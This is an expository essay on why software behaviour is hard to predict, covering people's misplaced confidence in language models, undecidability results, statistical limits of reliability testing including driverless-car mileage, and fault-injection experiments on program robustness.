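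Some of the failures seem to come from people wrongly expecting software to perform similarly on similar inputs. Llama-2 70B, a model released in 2023, correctly tracked which positions three football players held after a series of swaps. People then became more confident that it would solve an almost identically worded puzzle about the same players, but it got that one wrong.

Vafa and colleagues also scored how well people's expectations fit eight models. If *b* is a person's belief that the model will answer correctly, and *y* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, the score for one question is

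*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*).

The number α sets how much wrong answers matter. An α of 1 represents someone who uses the model whenever they are more than 50 per cent confident, and an α of 99 represents someone who requires 99 per cent confidence. The researchers averaged the score over 500 sampled pairs of questions and rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1. They used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs instead of asking people again.

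| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, matches people's expectations best at the lowest threshold and worst at the highest. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

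The table supports that only weakly. At α = 99 nearly all the weight falls on questions the model gets wrong, so the score is close to the average of 1 − *b* on those questions. People's average confidence on them was a little over 60 per cent for both GPT-4 and Alpaca, with a difference of only a point or two, and someone who insisted on 99 per cent confidence wouldn't act on a belief of 60. Because of the rescaling, GPT-4 also gets almost no credit for making fewer mistakes.

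The general argument doesn't depend on those exact figures. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is more capable, but a user who sees it solve a few hard problems may trust it with all of mathematics, and so get more wrong answers than a user who knows that the first can do only arithmetic.

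A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests where the expectations come from. The researchers collected answers to chemistry and logic questions from 15 people and from language models, and had others predict further answers without knowing which source they were judging. The predictors' confidence was a better guide to the people's answers than to the models'. This would fit if they had learned to judge competence from other people, who usually get easy questions right if they can answer a hard one. The evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment covered just two tasks and 15 people.

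All these findings concern models from 2023 and 2024. More recent work has looked at related questions. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tested whether people could tell how a model had reached an answer, rather than whether they could predict its next one. In the study, 80 people read a model's written reasoning and said which steps had depended on which. Nobody got more than half of the questions right, and neither a technical education nor frequent use of AI helped.

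*CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine thinking, includes a game in which players see a few numbers and judge which others probably belong with them. Given 15, 39 and 35, only two of 11 people thought 41 likely to belong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered yes in all ten runs, because all the numbers are odd. The people seem to have considered how close the numbers were as well as whether they were odd, and 41 lies just outside the thirties. The researchers chose this example because the disagreement was so large, so it is weak evidence of how often people and models disagree.

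Language models also misjudge what people expect of them. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) found that users had an average of 2.91 expectations of a reply. The strongest model anticipated only about 40 per cent of these, even when it could list far more than that average, and it did better on layout than on practical or legal needs. Pea's beginners wrongly assumed that the computer knew what they meant. Because that assumption is now partly right for language models, users may find it harder to notice when it is wrong.

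### Boxes, labels and the blank mind

None of these experiments shows that experience with physical objects causes mistakes about software. The learners who preferred straight lines were not thinking about programs, and the best-documented mistakes about programs seem to come from dealing with people or from school. An experimenter could test Dijkstra's claim directly by showing two groups the same few inputs and outputs, telling one group that the values came from a lever and the other that they came from a program, and asking both how sure they were about the values in between. If the two groups were equally sure, people would be applying their expectation of smoothness to software, though that expectation might not have come from physical objects.

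Teachers often compare a variable, which is a named place where a program keeps a value, to a box. This comparison comes closest to being a physical picture that leads people astray. In *Thinking out of the Box*, Hermans, Swidan and colleagues (2018) gave half their participants a short lesson using the box comparison and told the other half that a variable is like a label. The participants were visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, where the team recruited more than 600 people for this and one other study, according to a blog post of the same name.

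The box group gave better answers when a program stored one value in a variable, but the label group did better when the program then stored a second value in the same variable. A real box can hold two things, whereas in a program the second value replaces the first. The difference appeared mainly with text. With whole numbers, people tended to add the two values together. So a physical image did cause errors about code, but the errors concerned what one instruction does and had nothing to do with continuity. People made fewer of these errors when the image was a label, which is also an everyday object.

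Dijkstra would have wanted teachers to drop both comparisons. He thought computers were so unlike anything earlier that learners should approach them "with a blank mind" and consciously refuse to link them to what is familiar. The computing educator Guzdial replies in *Dijkstra Was Wrong About ‘Radical Novelty’* that this is probably impossible. According to the constructivist theory of learning, which goes back to the psychologist Jean Piaget, people learn anything new by connecting it to what they already know. Students who memorise something without this connection may pass the exam but be unable to use what they memorised.

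Guzdial grants that every metaphor breaks down somewhere, and his reply does not refute Dijkstra's warning about misleading analogies, because people may be unable to learn without analogies and still be misled by them. Dijkstra himself explained what was new about computers by comparing them with pencils and violins, if only to point out the difference.

Teachers have mostly continued to use analogies. Van der Werf, Zhang and colleagues found in *Variables in Practice* (2023) that introductory online courses often explain a variable as a box. The organisers of a teaching session at the software conference SPLASH (2018) compared a loop to a song with a refrain, and warned that the box analogy hampers understanding once a program assigns a second value to the same variable.

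Students also make up their own comparisons and switch between them. Guzdial describes videos of students working on recursion, in which a function calls itself. The students talk about the function "going" until something stops it, and then what happens "on the way back up", although nothing in the computer moves up or down. The videos show how students think about recursion, but not whether they would predict a program's behaviour better without these comparisons.

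## Mathematical limits on testing and prediction

Even someone with perfectly sound expectations about software could not predict everything a program will do. Logicians have proved that no general method can answer certain questions about programs, and testers can draw only limited statistical conclusions from watching a program that rarely fails.

### What no program can decide

Some programs eventually stop, while others run forever, for instance because a loop is waiting for something that never happens. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will stop. A proof that goes back to a 1936 paper by Turing shows that nobody can build a tool that solves this problem.

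Suppose a program *H* could take the text of any program *P* and any input *x*, and always finish with a correct answer to whether *P* stops on *x*. A programmer could then write another program, *D*, that takes the text of a program *P* and uses *H* to find out whether *P* stops when its input is its own text. *D* then loops forever if the answer is yes and stops at once if it is no. When *D* runs on its own text, it loops forever if *H* answers that it stops, and stops if *H* answers that it loops forever. *H* is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

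In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader result, now called Rice's theorem. It applies to any property that depends only on what a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No tool can determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. One example is adding two numbers correctly. To find out whether *P* stops on *x*, a programmer could write a program *Q* that first runs *P* on *x*, ignores the result, and then adds the two numbers it was given. If *P* stops, *Q* adds correctly. If *P* never stops, *Q* never reaches the addition. A tool that could tell whether any program adds correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for any other such property, as long as a program that never produces output lacks it. If such a program has the property, the argument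 works for the opposite property instead.

These theorems rule out a single method that always finishes and is right about every program. Individual programs can still be predictable, though proving what they will do may be hard. A loop counting down from ten to zero will clearly stop. Another program, only a few lines long, searches for positive whole numbers with *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*, where *n* is greater than 2, and stops if it finds any. Proving that it runs forever means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians some 350 years.

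Programmers can also restrict the kinds of programs they write. If a language allows only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start, every program in it stops. And a tool can be useful without always having an answer. Rice's theorem allows a tool that certifies some programs and gives no answer for the rest. Chaudhuri and colleagues built a tool of this kind to check continuity, and it could not prove that quicksort is continuous, although it is.

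The proof that the halting problem is undecidable also assumes a machine with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, *N*. If it receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same states forever. So it either stops within *N* steps or never stops, and in principle an observer could find out which by counting steps. But for the memory of a million two-state cells that Parnas described, *N* has more than 300,000 digits.

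### Counting the cases

A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At Meyer's rate of a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10²² years. A billion machines at that speed would still need 11 trillion years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. If the program also remembers earlier inputs, the tester has to try sequences of inputs, and there are far more of those.

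A program can be small enough to test on every possible input. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes tests of a control algorithm at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Each processor core ran 320 tests a second, and most of that time went on the oracle that checked the answers. Without the oracle, a core could run about a million cases a second. Ashmore estimates that in a day 32 cores could try every input to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags. That is 2²⁷ cases, about 134 million, which should take under four hours at 320 tests a second per core. With one more 8-bit number it would take 39 days, and with two more, 27 years.

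Testing part of the input space completely may also be enough. If a monitoring program has to shut a machine down in only a few million situations, testers can try them all. They would then know that the program never misses one, but not how often it shuts the machine down unnecessarily.

### What a clean record proves

When testers can't try every input, they can draw inputs at random from the operational profile and count the failures. Suppose every test has the same probability *p* of failing, whatever happened in the others. The chance that *n* tests all succeed is then (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. After a clean run, the testers can ask how large *p* could be before their result would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. The limit is where

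(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the program fails on at most one input in 1,000. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The same rule applies to hours of continuous running. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) calculate that supporting a claim of at most one failure in 100 million hours takes 300 million hours of running without a failure.

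Testing can readily support moderate claims of reliability. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a nuclear reactor whose main protection system relied on software. The design required that the system fail on no more than one in 1,000 of the occasions when the reactor had to be shut down. This target was modest because the reactor had other safeguards, including a simple backup system without software. The operator could simulate realistic emergencies, and if the system handled 4,603 of them without a failure, that would establish with 99 per cent confidence that it met the target.

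If the software fails partway through the test, the programmers have to fix the fault and test again. Littlewood and Wright object to simply restarting the same test, because a bad system that repeats it often enough will eventually pass by luck. Their alternative uses Bayes's rule and starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the software fails on the 1,000th emergency, it must then handle 5,635 more without a failure. If it fails on the last emergency of the test, it needs to handle only 2,033 more, because the longer run without failure beforehand also counts as evidence. The method does not account for the risk that the repair introduces a new fault.

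Under the same prior, a record without failures gives little assurance about the future. After *n* successes, the updated probability density of *p* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The chance that the next *n* tests also succeed is the average of (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* under that density, which is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or just over a half. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If all we know about a system is that it has run for a year without failing, it has about an even chance of running for another year without failing, and roughly one chance in eleven of running for ten more.

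### Rates too low to measure

Some systems have to do far better than one failure in 1,000. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, asked what it would take to test software that may fail with a probability of only 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. They worked at NASA, where flight control was the obvious example. If the software receives *K* inputs an hour and each causes a failure with probability *p*, the probability of at least one failure in *t* hours is

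*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*) ≈ 1 − exp(−*Kpt*).

A flight control program handles about ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in ten hours, so *p* can be no more than 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. A system that only just met this requirement would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. Running 10,000 copies side by side would cut that to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that testers can rarely afford more than ten. By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system met the requirement would take 3 × 10¹⁰ hours of testing without a failure.

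Testers can try to save time with a reliability growth model. They fix each bug as they find it, note how the failure rate falls, and extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with six programs from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one of them, the failure probability per input dropped from 0.98 at the first bug to 0.00077 at the sixth. A straight line through the logarithms of the six figures gives

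ln *p* = 0.2358 − 1.415*i*

for bug number *i*, so each repair makes the program about four times as reliable. On this trend, the program would meet the flight control requirement once 23 bugs were gone. But the 23rd would show up only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, and finding it at ten inputs a second would take 340,000 years. For the other programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

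These figures favour the method, because they assume that a trend fitted to six points continues for another eleven powers of ten. The saving is small because the last bug that has to be fixed must occur more often than the target rate, but by no more than the factor by which one repair improves reliability. If a repair makes the program four times as reliable, the model can't shorten the wait for the last bug by more than a factor of four. Butler and Finelli also reject multiplying together the small failure probabilities of independently written versions of a program, since the versions may fail together.

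They concede that slow systems are easier to test. A system that receives one input an hour handles only ten in a ten-hour mission, so each input can be allowed a higher probability of failure. In the table below, the middle column gives their expected test times for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per mission, if each test takes a tenth of a second. The right-hand column gives the times at 10,240 tests a second, the rate that Ashmore's 32 cores could run.

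| Inputs in actual use | Ten tests a second | 10,240 tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years | 1,100 years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years | 1.9 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years | 11 days |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years | 11 hours |
| 1 a month | 16 days | 23 minutes |

With a thousand times as many cores, even the testing time in the top row would fall to about a year. Cheap computing has therefore weakened the argument since 1993, at least for small programs that treat every input separately. Flight control software usually stores information from earlier in the flight that affects how it responds to later inputs, so testers have to simulate whole flights. The simulated flights must also contain each kind of rare event about as often as real flights do, but nobody has records of what happens once in a billion flights.

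Many software faults cause failures only rarely. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM studied the faults that customers had reported in nine of the company's large software products. He estimated that about a third of them would each cause a failure on a given machine only once every 5,000 years or so, on average. Customers found these faults because a great many machines ran the same software. A product with 5,000 such faults would still fail about once a year on every machine, because the failure rates add up, and fixing any one fault would make no noticeable difference. This gives some support to the judgement of Avižienis and colleagues that most of the faults left in large software are elusive.

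### Adding what is already known

Most assessors know something about a program before they test it. They may have a proof of some of its properties, or know how earlier programs by the same team turned out. But few could honestly state a probability for every possible failure rate, as Bayes's rule requires. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only part of this belief and assumes the worst about the rest.

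For example, suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the program has no faults that could ever cause a failure, and has no opinion about how often it fails otherwise. Let *u* be the chance that a faulty version would pass *n* tests. If the program does pass *n* tests, the probability of a failure in the next *n* is

½*u*(1 − *u*) / (½ + ½*u*) = *u*(1 − *u*)/(1 + *u*).

This is at most about 0.17 for any *u*, so the assessor can be at least 83 per cent sure of another *n* successes, compared with about 50 per cent for someone who starts from the uniform prior. An assessor who was 90 per cent sure at the start can be at least 97 per cent sure.

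Ladkin and Littlewood describe the predictions of published work along these lines as more practical but still conservative. The predictions are conservative only about what the assessor's initial belief leaves unspecified. The assessor still needs a basis for the initial 50 per cent, and if that figure is too high, so is the result. The gain also shrinks over longer periods. For a run a thousand times as long as the test, the assessor's confidence falls back to little more than 50 per cent, because the software might have a fault too rare for the tests to reveal.

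### Driverless cars

The best-known recent use of this arithmetic is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, crashes killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

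Real fleets will have some failures, and measuring a rate takes more driving than putting a ceiling on it. To estimate a rate to within 20 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, takes (1.96/0.2)², or 96, events. Kalra and Paddock worked out the mileage for deaths and for reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common:

| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no worse than for human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
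| Estimate the rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Detect a rate 20 per cent below that of human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. In the commentary *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) pointed out that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks, and that widespread deployment would be the true test.

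Waymo, the driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel by the end of June 2026, in five American metropolitan areas. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about three where human drivers would have had 58. The reduction in injury crashes is far larger than chance would explain. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 161 million miles was the distance needed to detect a 20 per cent improvement, and a larger improvement takes fewer miles to detect.

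The mileage is still too small to settle the question about deaths, as Waymo itself says. Waymo also does not report deaths separately from serious injuries. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would give 94.8 per cent confidence that the cars' death rate is no higher than the national rate in 2013, just short of the 95 per cent that Kalra and Paddock used.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports this. It counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and found 68 per cent fewer of them than for human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The reduction was 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the cars had a slightly higher crash rate than people. IIHS could not calculate rates for other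 companies because they don't publish their mileage.

Waymo changed its software many times over those miles, and its figures combine all the versions. Strictly, a failure rate established by testing applies only to the version tested. Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that testers must start counting again after every change unless they can show that the change doesn't matter. By that standard, the current version has a much shorter record than 271.3 million miles. Waymo replies that vehicle safety researchers often combine data from different versions, and even different manufacturers, to measure the overall effect of a technology, and that it assesses each new release separately before using it. The combined record is good evidence that the company has been producing safe versions, but weaker evidence that a new release is safe.

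### When the inputs change

All these calculations assume that future inputs will come from the same operational profile as the tests. If a share ε of future inputs are of a kind the tests never included, the failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n* + ε, because the program might fail on all of them. For example, if testers have shown that a program fails on at most one input in 10,000, but one future input in 100 is of a new kind, the program could fail on about one input in 100. To claim a failure rate of one in a billion, testers would have to know the profile to within about one part in a billion, and extra testing does not provide that knowledge.

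Ladkin and Littlewood therefore insist that the two profiles be identical, not just similar. They give the example of software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. Its operating records would probably contain no such episode, since nobody would count maintenance as normal use. If a new customer's equipment occasionally happens to send that combination, the software will fail, even though the inputs otherwise match the old ones.

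Sometimes nobody knows all of a program's inputs. In another of their cases, developers had deliberately avoided using satellite navigation signals in a program and assured assessors that it did not depend on them. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

Daniels and Tudor think the assumption fails for most software. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020. The rule of three would put its failure rate at no more than one failure in about 11,700 hours, but it would fail the next day. They also imagine a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs. It works 65,535 times and then goes wrong because the counter returns to zero.

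Defenders of the statistics can answer that neither example meets the conditions for using them, because four years without a leap day are not a fair sample of the calendar and runs that share a counter are not separate trials. Ladkin and Littlewood apply the second point to a customer who claims 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system. They count everything between switching the system on and switching it off as a single trial, so there are far fewer trials than hours. Since the exact sequence of inputs in a trial will almost certainly never recur, they find it implausible that anyone could show that the future profile of inputs will be the same. The two sides largely agree on operating systems, at least, but the safety standards disagree. IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial equipment, recommends statistical testing, while DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software,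 does not allow developers to use failure rates for software in the way they use them for hardware.

Driverless cars show that a good record can continue despite some change in the operational profile. Waymo says that its results held up as it extended its service to airports and gathered enough miles for a comparison in Atlanta, which has different roads and traffic. But its published comparison leaves out motorways, and none of the five areas it covers gets much snow, so the 271.3 million miles are a poor guide to how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter. A clean record also gives little assurance against attackers, because they deliberately choose inputs that make the software fail.

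## Experiments that disturb running programs

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a talk in Pasadena in September 1948, the mathematician John von Neumann compared how living things and computers deal with errors. Parts of an organism malfunction all the time, but the organism keeps working and repairs the damage at leisure. Engineers, by contrast, built computers to make errors "as conspicuous, as disastrous, as possible", so that someone could find the faulty part and replace it at once.

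There were two reasons for stopping a machine at its first fault. A machine that has begun to go wrong rarely recovers by itself and will probably get worse. Also, engineers located a fault by working out which half of the machine contained it, then which half of that half, and this method fails if there are several faults, so it was better to stop before a second one appeared. Von Neumann criticised this practice as "overcaution, generated by ignorance".

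He thought the way computers write numbers was partly to blame. A nerve signals a pressure by how often it fires, perhaps 125 times a second for a high pressure and 71 times for a lower one. It takes a million pulses to express a number of about a million by counting, and losing one hardly matters. Twenty binary digits can express the same number, but an error in the first digit changes it by 524,288.

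Von Neumann guessed that in nearly 30 per cent of the steps in a long calculation, a single error could ruin the whole result. Experimenters have since measured something similar by changing values inside running programs and checking the output.

### Adding one to a number

In *Correctness Attraction* (2016), Danglot, Preux and colleagues tested Dijkstra's claim that changing a single bit can have drastic consequences. They used ten Java programs of 42 to 568 lines, some textbook exercises and some from widely used libraries. In each run they added 1 to one whole number at one moment, let the program finish, and checked the output. They repeated this for every evaluation of every whole-number expression in the code, which took 2.5 million runs. In a second experiment, of about 409,000 runs, they reversed one true-or-false value per run, which often sent the program down the wrong branch.

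Their oracles were exact. A sorted list had to contain all the original numbers in the right order, and a decrypted message had to match the original. (Two numerical programs were allowed an error of a millionth.)

| Program | Correct after adding 1 | Correct after reversing a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detection in images | 94% | 72% |
| Roots of equations (Laguerre's method) | 90% | 84% |
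| Longest common sequence | 89% | 55% |
| Quicksort | 77% | 47% |
| File compression | 76% | 0.8% |
| Sudoku solver | 68% | 53% |
| RSA encryption | 54% | 50% |
| Linear regression | 47% | 0.04% |
| RC4 encryption | 38% | 8% |
| MD5 | 29% | 1% |

The average program survived 66 per cent of the additions and 37 per cent of the reversals. The differences between programs partly reflect what they are for. The edge detector averages neighbouring pixels, so one slightly brighter pixel rarely matters. MD5 condenses a text into a short fingerprint, and its designers wanted any change to the text to produce a completely different fingerprint.

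Where in a program the disturbance occurs matters even more. Quicksort picks one entry of a list as a "pivot", moves smaller entries before it and larger ones after it, and then sorts each part the same way. Of the 41 expressions that Danglot and colleagues disturbed in it, 19 never caused a wrong result and three always did. One of the harmless expressions gives the position of the pivot, since quicksort works with any entry as the pivot. Across all ten programs, adding 1 was always harmless at 255 of 1,221 places. Danglot and colleagues count another 366 as fragile, although at least in quicksort these include places where some runs still gave the right result.

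They conclude that Dijkstra's view of software as fragile is not always true. But Dijkstra said only that a single bit *can* have drastic consequences, and the three fatal expressions in quicksort fit that claim. For these programs, the experiment refutes the stronger claim that small disturbances usually ruin the result. Adding 1 also differs from changing a single bit, because it can change several. Raising 7 to 8 changes four bits, from 0111 to 1000.

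Danglot and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with similar results. Li and Yeung (2007) flipped single bits, as faulty hardware sometimes does, in six multimedia and artificial intelligence programs. Most runs still produced output that a user would accept, which is a looser standard than exact correctness. Wang and colleagues (2003) forced programs to take the wrong path at a branch once per run, and about half the time this made no difference.

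### How a disturbance disappears

One of Danglot's examples is a small loop that counts down to 1 from a number called the bound. At each step it divides the count by 4, drops the remainder, and merges the result into a running value, *acc*, which starts at 0. Merging sets a binary digit of *acc* to 1 if that digit is 1 in either number. For example, merging 1 (binary 01) into 2 (binary 10) gives 3 (binary 11), and merging 1 again changes nothing. Once a digit of *acc* is 1, no later step can turn it back into a 0.

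With a bound of 8, the loop should return 3. In the last column, 1 is added to the count at the second step, so the program divides 8 instead of 7.

| Count | Value merged | *acc*, undisturbed | *acc*, disturbed at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The disturbance makes *acc* wrong for one step, and the next step corrects it. A disturbance at the first step doesn't make *acc* wrong at all, because 9 divided by 4 is still 2 when the remainder is dropped.

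With a bound of 3, the loop should return 0. Adding 1 at the first step makes the program divide 4 instead of 3, merge a 1 into *acc*, and return 1. Of the 4,950 possible disturbances of this kind for bounds below 100, only five give a wrong result, all at the first step, for bounds of 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63. Each of these bounds is one less than a power of two, so adding 1 creates a new binary digit that the undisturbed loop would never set. For bounds below 1,000, there would be 499,500 disturbances and eight failures. A tester who tried a thousand of those disturbances at random would have about a 98 per cent chance of seeing no failures.

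In this loop, masking happens because division discards the remainder. Danglot and colleagues examined 20 places where programs tolerated disturbances especially well, and found several other mechanisms. Laguerre's method improves a guess until it is close enough to a root, so a disturbance usually only adds rounds. If the Sudoku solver misses one of the numbers given in a puzzle, it solves an easier puzzle, usually with the same answer. Sometimes adding 1 makes a table one row too large, and the program never uses the extra row. At those places in the Sudoku solver, subtracting 1 instead made every run fail, because the program needed a row that wasn't there.

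Some of the apparent robustness came from the choice of inputs. The texts given to MD5 were all 100 characters long, and at that length the program could skip several rounds of one loop without harm. Skipping the same rounds with a text of 10,000 characters broke the result. Elsewhere, MD5 adds 8 to the length of the text, divides by 64 and drops the remainder. Adding an extra 1 before the division makes no difference for a text of 100 characters, but it would change the result for one of 119 by raising the sum from 127 to 128, a multiple of 64. The researchers accept that their percentages may be too high for this reason.

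Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, explains masking as a loss of information. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes in up to 64 bits of information and puts out 32. The result 8, for example, could come from 3 and 5 or from 2 and 6, so a disturbance that changes one pair into the other doesn't change the result. Nearly all programs discard information in this way, and a disturbance is more likely to disappear the more operations it passes through.

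Langdon used genetic programming, in which a computer breeds programs by recombining the ones that score best. After a thousand generations he had ten programs for producing the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, in which each number is the sum of the previous two). Each program was a tree of nested operations with the output at the root. On each of 20 test cases, he replaced the values in every tree with random numbers, one at a time. The output stayed the same in 99.7 per cent of these 9.7 million trials. The share of disturbances that still had an effect fell a hundredfold over every 14 to 23 levels of nesting.

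The size of the disturbance hardly mattered. Adding 1 gave almost the same results as substituting a random 32-bit number, since multiplying by zero removes an error of a billion as completely as an error of one. This robustness therefore differs from the continuity that Parnas and Dijkstra had in mind, in which a small disturbance is safer than a large one.

The figure of 99.7 per cent is a poor guide to ordinary software. Nothing limited the size of the evolved programs, and the largest had 131,159 parts for a job that a human programmer could do in a few lines. Much of the code had no effect on the answer. In the smallest program, with 771 parts, 7.5 per cent of the places affected the output on at least one test, compared with about 0.1 per cent in the largest. Five of the ten programs did not get the whole sequence right. Langdon also supplied each calculation with the undisturbed earlier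 answers, so an error in one Fibonacci number could not spread to the next.

*Deep Mutations have Little Impact* (2024) reports an experiment with random changes to the code of VIPS, a human-written image-processing program in C. More than 53 per cent of the altered versions compiled and gave identical output. Apart from errors that the program's own checks caught, almost no change more than 30 nested function calls deep affected the output, even if it had altered data or the path through the code.

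Some properties of a large program can also vary more smoothly than its correctness does. Langdon and Bruce tuned the memory settings of gem5, a program of a million lines, according to an abstract listed on Genetic Improvement of Software's *The 14th International Workshop on Genetic Improvement @ICSE 2025* (2025). They found that its memory use responded far more smoothly than people commonly assume, and they reduced it by 11 per cent without slowing the program down. But programmers provide these settings for tuning, and a bad choice wastes memory without making the answers wrong.

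Masking protects users from faults but also hides them from testers. If an error usually fades before it reaches the output, tests that check only the output will usually miss the fault that caused it, and the fault will stay in the program until some input lets the error through. Langdon (2024) cites this as a reason companies prefer to test modules separately, and proposes putting many checks inside programs so that errors travel only a short way before they are detected. In the Fibonacci programs, a check had to be within five to seven levels of a disturbance to catch most errors. Von Neumann's engineers wanted conspicuous errors because they understood their machines poorly, but Langdon's argument would apply even to someone who understood the machine perfectly.

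### Permanent changes to the code

Danglot and colleagues disturbed each run only once. A fault in the code is there every time the program reaches the faulty line, so a program can survive a single disturbance more easily than a fault.

In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) permanently altered 22 programs, from bubble sort to web servers, by copying, deleting or swapping random statements or machine instructions. They ran each altered version on the program's tests. On average, 36.8 per cent of the versions passed every test.

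An altered version can pass because the change is harmless or because the tests are weak. The researchers tried to separate the two by changing only code that the tests ran. For four small sorting programs, whose tests covered all of the code, an average of 26.7 per cent of altered versions passed. For programs taken from real projects the average was 43.7 per cent, but their tests ran only about 38 per cent of the code on average. An image library passed all ten of its tests after 90 per cent of the changes to its machine instructions, probably more because the tests were weak than because the changes were harmless.

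Schulte and colleagues also read 35 altered versions of bubble sort that had passed, and found that all of them still sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of their output, and ten changed internal values that did not affect the result. Most or all of the passing versions of bubble sort were therefore correct, but only about a quarter of changes produced such a version.

When the researchers required only that the altered versions of bubble sort compile and run without crashing, 84.8 per cent passed. So more than half of all the changes produced a program that ran to the end but failed the proper tests. In this small program, at least, wrong answers were several times as common as crashes.

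A program can also accumulate many random changes and still pass its tests. The researchers applied random changes to an insertion sort of 175 instructions, kept the versions that still passed, and changed those again. After 250 rounds they still had a hundred working versions. In another experiment they planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 altered versions of each, without using the test that would have exposed the bug. For eight of the programs, at least one altered version passed that test. This can happen because many different programs usually satisfy the same specification, and random changes sometimes turn one into another.

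### Why robust programs still fail abruptly

Even if most disturbances have no effect, a few can still cause severe failures. If 99.7 per cent of disturbances are harmless, a thousand independent ones have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one that changes the output. Neither percentage measures how bad that change will be.

Random disturbances also represent real faults poorly. Programmers make mistakes in the places they find difficult, and testing then removes the faults that break most runs. Most of the faults that remain show up only rarely, so well-tested software can still fail abruptly even if it would keep working through most random disturbances.

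### Continuing after a memory error

Some engineers have tried to build programs that behave more like von Neumann's organisms. In 2004 Martin Rinard and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed failure-oblivious computing, which deals with a common error in C programs. A program that reserves space for 100 characters and then writes 120 will overwrite whatever is stored next to it. This can crash the program or let an attacker take control of it. Programmers can have the compiler add checks that stop the program at the first such write, but then anyone who can trigger the error in a server can shut it down.

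Rinard's compiler added the same checks but let the program continue. The added code discarded any write outside the reserved space and supplied an invented value for any read outside it. The invented values ran through the small whole numbers, so a loop that needed to read a particular one before stopping would eventually read it. Schulte and colleagues mention the method as an example of trading correctness for availability, which suits applications such as web servers.

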